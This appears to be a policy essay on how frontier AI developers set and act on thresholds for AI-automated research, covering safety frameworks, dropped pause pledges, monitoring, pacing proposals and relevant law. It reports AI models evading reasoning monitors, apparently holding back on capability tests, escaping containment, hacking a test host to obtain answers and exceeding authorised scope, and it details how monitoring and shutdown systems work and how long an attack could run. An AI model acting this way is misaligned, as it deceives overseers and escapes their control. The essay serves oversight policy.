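Monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions do not. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned in September that the method was becoming less useful. Kumari reports that he attributed this to models getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and to improvements in pre-training that allow them to do more without writing their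 reasoning down. OpenAI is exploring ways to combine monitoring of a model's reasoning with monitoring of its internal activity.

According to thezvi, monitors that can see both a model's reasoning and its actions could, for now, detect particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The kind of corrupted research that OpenAI describes is much harder to detect, because each step may look like ordinary work or an honest mistake.

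Google foresaw that monitoring might stop working. In September 2025, its framework described a level at which Google could not rule out that a model would seriously undermine human control, even if people monitored the model's outputs. Where the framework should have listed protections against this, Google wrote only that it was researching them, and it did not yet have a way to check for the hazard.

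Measuring what models can do is also getting harder. OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had made very little progress in biology, and some of its scores had fallen slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. The results may also differ because the groups tested different skills. If thezvi is right, forecasts based on scores from models that hold back will be too low.

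### How often a list of hazards needs a review

Google promises to update its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. If AI progress speeds up to 2x its earlier rate, a yearly review has to cover what used to be two years of progress, and at 5x, five years. A five-year gap between reviews would have meant relying on a list of hazards written in 2019, the year of GPT-2, until 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model.

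If reviews took no time, keeping the old margin would require one every six months at 2x and about every ten weeks at 5x. Suppose instead that a review takes three months and describes the models that exist when it starts. With one review a year, each list is 15 months old by the time the next replaces it. The last column of the table shows how often a new review would have to start so that no list ever had to cover more than 15 months of progress at the earlier pace.

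| Pace | Earlier progress in one year | Time between reviews if they take no time | Time between reviews if each takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 year | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2x | 2 years | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 3x | 3 years | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5x | 5 years | 2.4 months | None |

At 3x, each new review would start before the last had finished. At 5x, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months did before, so every list would be at the limit on the day it was finished. Above 5x, adding reviewers could not preserve the old margin unless they also worked faster.

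AI might help them do so. If a review took a fifth of the work time at 5x, it would be ready in under three weeks, and a new one every ten weeks would be enough. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace required AI to make its researchers about ten times as fast. She assumes that software progress must speed up two to three times and that researchers and chips for experiments matter equally. Researchers must then speed up by the square of that, or 4x to 9x, which she raises to about 10x because ideas get harder to find. If AI sped up reviewers even half as much, they could keep pace with a doubling.

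Reviews also involve outside experts, boards and sometimes governments, which are harder to speed up. And if reviewers rely on AI to find and describe hazards, the AI could give them the misleading accounts described in OpenAI's threat model.

Yearly reviews were already too slow before METR found a doubling in the pace of progress. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. Nine months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced an early update because a single annual report could not keep up. Between January and August, the time horizon on software tasks had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours. At double the pace, an update would be needed after four and a half months.

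Company definitions can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its High level 19 months after writing the definition of that level. If OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in October 2025, as Anthropic's seems to have done, those 19 months included roughly as much progress as 32 months at the earlier pace.

The right interval also depends on how hazards appear, since one new training method might create several at once and a year of steady gains in programming might create none. A company could therefore review its list after any surprising result as well as at fixed intervals. Google's rule allows for this, but someone has to recognise that the result is a reason to start a review.

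### What people could still foresee in late 2026

When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High level, people could still name many of the hazards of automated AI research. Before the model existed, they had already described how a model might corrupt research or run without permission. In hacking, they no longer had a further level to plan for. Forecasting was worse, at least outside the companies. Anthropic could expect to reach its 2x threshold soon, but experienced outsiders had badly underestimated the pace and disagreed widely about the following year.

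Checking was the weakest of all, and it had weakened before OpenAI's announcement. People could still reach some conclusions about particular models. METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe even though they had plausibly crossed the company's 2x threshold, but METR had far more private information than outsiders usually get, and the models were less capable than later ones.

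An earlier pace threshold might have given companies more time to work on this problem, but it would not have revealed the problem, because models can learn to recognise tests and evade monitoring even if progress never speeds up. If a company can identify sabotage as a hazard but cannot tell whether its model would commit it, the company needs protections that work in either case, such as limits on what the model can access and independent repetition of important experiments. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI development can go.

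## What developers must do once a threshold is reached

A developer that crosses an AI research threshold can tighten its security, restrict what its AI does inside the company, publish its findings or stop building better models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each promised a different mix of these measures, and only OpenAI's rules for this threshold include an outright halt.

### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

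When a model reaches High for AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, but lists no other protection specific to that level. A model that reaches High for hacking also needs safeguards against misuse before release. Before OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company, it requires safeguards against the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Safeguards for internal use would suit AI research at least as well, since that research happens inside the company, but OpenAI does not list them for AI self-improvement.

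Two of OpenAI's general rules partly fill the gap. The company promises not to deploy any model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. It may also require a report on its safeguards against the model pursuing unintended goals if the model can carry out a long series of actions without direction.

OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company will halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Its framework contains no such standard for self-improvement, so reaching Critical would trigger the halt unless OpenAI had written one by then.

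Taken literally, "specified" means the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what safeguards would be good enough, even if engineers have not yet built them. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so the more sensible reading is that OpenAI needs both the standard and working safeguards. Under either reading, OpenAI would be writing its own standard while each extra week of the halt delayed its best model.

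Hacking is the only category in which OpenAI has reached Critical, so it provides the only example of how the halt works in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some of Astra's training and testing already met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped only the unsafe work on Astra.

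Keeping a model in a secure environment is a reasonable way to handle hacking, because a model that can't get out can't attack anyone outside. It would work less well for self-improvement. A perfectly contained model could still find better training methods, which researchers could use to build the next model too fast.

### Google's security levels

Google bases its security requirements on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that RAND's level 3 is strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups. Higher levels are meant to deter states, but Painter notes that people disagree about how far that is possible.

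Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for a model that can fully automate a research team's work. It chose the lower level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who had only the model's weights would gain less. Stronger security would also slow Google's own research. The first reason gets weaker as models take over more of the work, since a stolen model that can organise research by itself depends less on the company's working methods.

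Both recommendations have exceptions. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every leading company reached the automation level with weak security, Google could fall short of level 4 and still follow its framework. Google says the whole field has to adopt level 4, because protecting one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another.

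Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level or puts one to high-risk use internally. Further development does not require one. This exemption is sensible for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since training it harms nobody, but the danger from automated AI research comes from the next round of development. The safety case will still cover much of that danger if Google counts its researchers' own use of the model as high-risk.

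The first version of Google's framework mentioned a pause as a possible step if the protections were not ready. In version 3.1, Google sets conditions for continuing development but does not promise to stop if it fails to meet them. It does aim to inform governments if a model at one of its critical levels poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

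Developers' safety policies used to commonly include a commitment to stop development if worrying capabilities emerged before the right protections were in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed this commitment among them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set firm duties at both of its AI research levels. If a model could fully automate entry-level research, Anthropic had to protect it from theft by well-equipped non-state attackers and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing unintended goals. If a model could dramatically accelerate progress, Anthropic had to protect it from state attackers. The company would pause training if it could not provide the required security.

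Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

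Anthropic's new policy relies on published plans and regular Risk Reports. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed its AI research threshold, it may continue training, but it must tell its board, explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and, in some cases, get an outside review.

Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The obvious criticism is that a pledge that lapses when a rival is close will lapse when the company is most tempted to neglect safety. A year earlier, Painter had given another reason to keep pledges to pause. In his experience, executives see the teams that build new models as essential and treat safety and security as nice to have. They hire more security staff once they realise that poor security could stop them from building the next model. A company that has promised to continue anyway has less incentive to do so.

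Painter also described how METR's original proposal had dealt with competition. A developer could cross its own red line if it believed that stopping would make the world more dangerous, but it would have to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and make clear to its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. He thought companies still had to work out exactly what these duties involved. Such a clause would have dealt with Anthropic's worry about rivals while still discouraging developers from crossing the line.

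In Anthropic's defence, a pledge it did not expect to keep would have misled people about how safe they were. But dropping the pledge puts more responsibility on outsiders, because if crossing the threshold leads mainly to a report, they have to read it and act on it.

Besides the report he promised after METR's finding, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish announced no new protection and no slower pace.

### What OpenAI did about GPT-6.2 Astra

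OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but this added little to the company's duties. The model had also reached Critical for hacking and High for biology, and those levels already required strong security and safeguards against misuse.

thezvi quotes OpenAI as having applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the two GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing. It also limited access to less restricted versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. For example, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer hacking requests only to a small group it had approved separately.

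Many of these measures began with earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass a test of its behaviour before anyone used it internally. So most of the protections around GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have existed even if OpenAI had rated it below High for self-improvement.

thezvi's verdict on the steps is that "they are not nothing", but he does not expect them to be enough if it mattered most. He also saw no plan to stop the model evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

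The day after it published its finding, OpenAI explained how it manages risk from training to deployment. In the research stage, before employees use a model for practical work, OpenAI is least sure the model will behave, so it relies mostly on containment. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, in restricted software environments on virtual machines (simulated computers separate from the real one). It also cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out, to test whether the barriers would hold against a model of similar ability.

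Developers have to loosen containment when employees start using the model for real work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that models in internal use may have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour, technical limits and live monitoring. It has also built a "Control Room" that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The shutdown is built into the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

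Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for many emergencies, provided that someone notices the problem. In the alarm system that Help Net Security described in August, software examines the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An attack could therefore run for about an hour before the pause, even if every part of the system met its target. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

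OpenAI did not announce any limit on how much research GPT-6.2 Astra may do or how fast the company may go.

### Why OpenAI stopped training in 2026

OpenAI did slow down several times in 2026. Accidents, tests of behaviour and hacking abilities prompted those decisions, not an AI research threshold.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Use of an unreleased model | The model got onto the internet and published test results it had been told to keep private | Not stated |
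| July–August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Critical hacking ability | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training got around its network isolation | 11 days |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | It dropped the planned October release |

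Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the first case and the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In that attack, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's database, which contained the answers to the test. The public had no access to the model versions involved in either case.

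OpenAI later said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack to make its training systems more secure. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that Astra had not been involved in the attack and that OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

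According to IT之家, the September pause began after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

The table's reason for GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which was more specific than OpenAI's own explanation.

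These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because research was going too fast. After an accident, staff can see what went wrong and know roughly when they have fixed it. A doubling in the pace of research doesn't reveal a particular fault to fix, so executives would have to stop work that was going unusually well, without a completed repair as the signal to restart.

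An AI research threshold would be most useful when there have been no accidents. If OpenAI's models had behaved perfectly in 2026 but doubled the company's pace of research, none of the pauses in the table would have happened for the reasons given, and reaching the High threshold would not have required a pause either.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that OpenAI would rewrite its Preparedness Framework in response to the incidents, with regular monitoring and added protection against dangerous hacking abilities. In November, OpenAI was still using its 2025 levels for self-improvement.

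### Protections that take years to build

A company can limit a model's permissions in an afternoon, but security against a hostile state takes longer to build. Painter argued that automated AI research may call for this level of security because, once AI can do the research itself, nobody can confidently predict an upper limit on how fast it will improve. A company can then no longer rule out that its models will soon be able to help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. He thought that security against a state and convincing evidence that a model was under control might not be technically possible yet.

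The burden also depends on the size of the company. Painter noted that some developers had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the stronger security requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team to security. A company with thousands of employees can build the same protections while most of its staff continue their other work.

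If a company starts building the protections only when it crosses the threshold, it has to either pause until they are ready or continue without them. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in August 2026, when raising the security of its training systems took substantial engineering work and, as Help Net Security reported, caused significant costs and delays to its research. Those upgrades took weeks, but some of the protections needed at the Critical level could take years.

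OpenAI wrote in its framework that Critical self-improvement would require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that it would need to have made "significant progress" on them by the time one of its models reached High. GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached High, so OpenAI should already have made that progress, but it did not say how to measure it.

The gap between High and Critical can be short. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, and named its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later. If self-improvement followed the same schedule, OpenAI would reach Critical in June 2027. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take two years or more, so OpenAI would have had to start by June 2025, about two months after it wrote the definition. Self-improvement may well take longer than hacking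 did, but IFP notes that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, which leaves little more than two years at most.

A company could therefore introduce its protections at different times. It might switch on monitoring when a model reaches High, but start designing more secure data centres as soon as it forecasts that a model will reach High within two years. It would spend some of the money earlier than necessary but waste little of it.

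### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the developers' frameworks. None of them sets a maximum pace for AI research or requires a halt when AI speeds it up.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that developers should consider when looking for serious risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose broadly similar duties, including prompt reporting of serious safety incidents.

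OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It treats self-improvement as one of several possible causes of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers, based on how much a model can do by itself and how well it can deceive. At the middle tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evades many methods of detection. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

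None of the tiers depends on the pace of progress. A model that doubled the speed of OpenAI's research but was bad at hiding its actions would not fit either of the upper two tiers. It could still meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold if the speedup later reached 5x.

The legal document is also stricter in that it sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the legal document's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models used internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. Faster research inside the company could easily fall outside those processes.

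OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says can go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI offers a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the one California requires it to publish. A regulator might therefore find it hard to argue that breaking the promise violated the legally required framework.

The laws still help make the threshold useful. A company that has to publish its framework can't quietly change the rules after a model crosses a threshold, and incident reports might have revealed the July escapes even if OpenAI had wanted to hide them. To cover AI research properly, lawmakers would have to ask about it directly. IFP recommends that Congress require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research.

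### Proposals to pace AI research

In a July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, not to impose an immediate slowdown. IFP points out that the letter is general enough to cover many policies and proposes a more precise version.

In IFP's version, the government specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. Only companies that cross a threshold get incentives to move people and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. As with the first if-then commitments, people who doubt that a takeoff is possible can still agree to the rule.

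Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for automated research on better models, 30% for customers and 10% for safety. After crossing a threshold, it might cut the research share to 30%, raise the customers' share to 45% and put 25% into safety. It would still be improving its models, and IFP accepts that this paced research could bring much faster progress than today's. IFP wants to avoid progress so fast that a jump as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking arrives every week or every day.

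IFP does not say what rate of AI progress would be too fast, or how long policymakers would have to respond once a company reached it. It proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. The other two measures depend on competitors and governments.

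Companies judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, a weakness that embedded evaluators would fix. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that much of the testing still took place inside the companies, despite their own calls for independent assessment. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can produce a useful estimate of the pace if they get enough access, but METR had no power to declare the threshold crossed.

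A company could agree in advance that a finding by outside evaluators would trigger its duties. At Anthropic, for example, a finding by METR that AI had doubled the pace of progress could automatically require an outside review. This would remove the company's temptation to avoid its duties by describing a 1.97x speedup as less than double. It would also make evaluators' independence much more important, because a company could try to choose lenient ones or limit what they see.

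Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes another condition that OpenAI set in September. OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It added that the decision to go ahead had to depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI resume development after reaching the Critical threshold once it has the right safeguards. OpenAI has not explained who would make the democratic choice, so the condition is not yet enforceable.

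### The problem of competitors

The main objection to all of these proposals is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. The risk from a takeoff would remain, and a less careful company would be managing it. The same objection applies if either the United States or China slows down alone.

A faster pace makes the objection stronger. If a company is 10 points ahead on a capabilities index and its closest rival gains 15 points a year, the company could pause for eight months before the rival caught up. If the rival's pace doubles to 30 points a year, the company could pause for only four. A promise to pause only with a significant lead, like Anthropic's, therefore allows shorter pauses as everyone speeds up. But if AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lead grows and the leader can pause for longer.

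OpenAI's pauses suggest that a developer can stop training briefly and keep releasing new models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, yet still released new flagship models in September and November. Anthropic did catch up over the year. thezvi notes that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic had previously trailed. The pauses probably explain little of that change, but executives may be less willing to pause next time.

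Companies have also reserved the right to relax their own requirements. OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than that developer. This is better than silently matching the weakest competitor, but standards could still fall step by step as each company adjusts to the others.

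Supporters of pacing reply that the objection is a reason for a shared rule. If every leading company has to slow down at the same threshold, none loses its place. Business Today reports that OpenAI made a similar argument for international standards, saying they could solve collective action problems.

A shared rule works only if companies and governments can check that others are following it. IFP therefore recommends developing technology to verify how chips are used, including a data centre built so that outsiders could check everything it does. It also wants US officials to use their talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

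IFP also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States a longer lead and more time to deal with the risks. This conflicts with the aim of verifying a slowdown, since China has less reason to help a country that is trying to hold it back. IFP argues for doing both because a lead is useful if cooperation fails, and because verification takes time to develop. Work on verification, like work on security against states, would have to be under way well before any company crossed the threshold.
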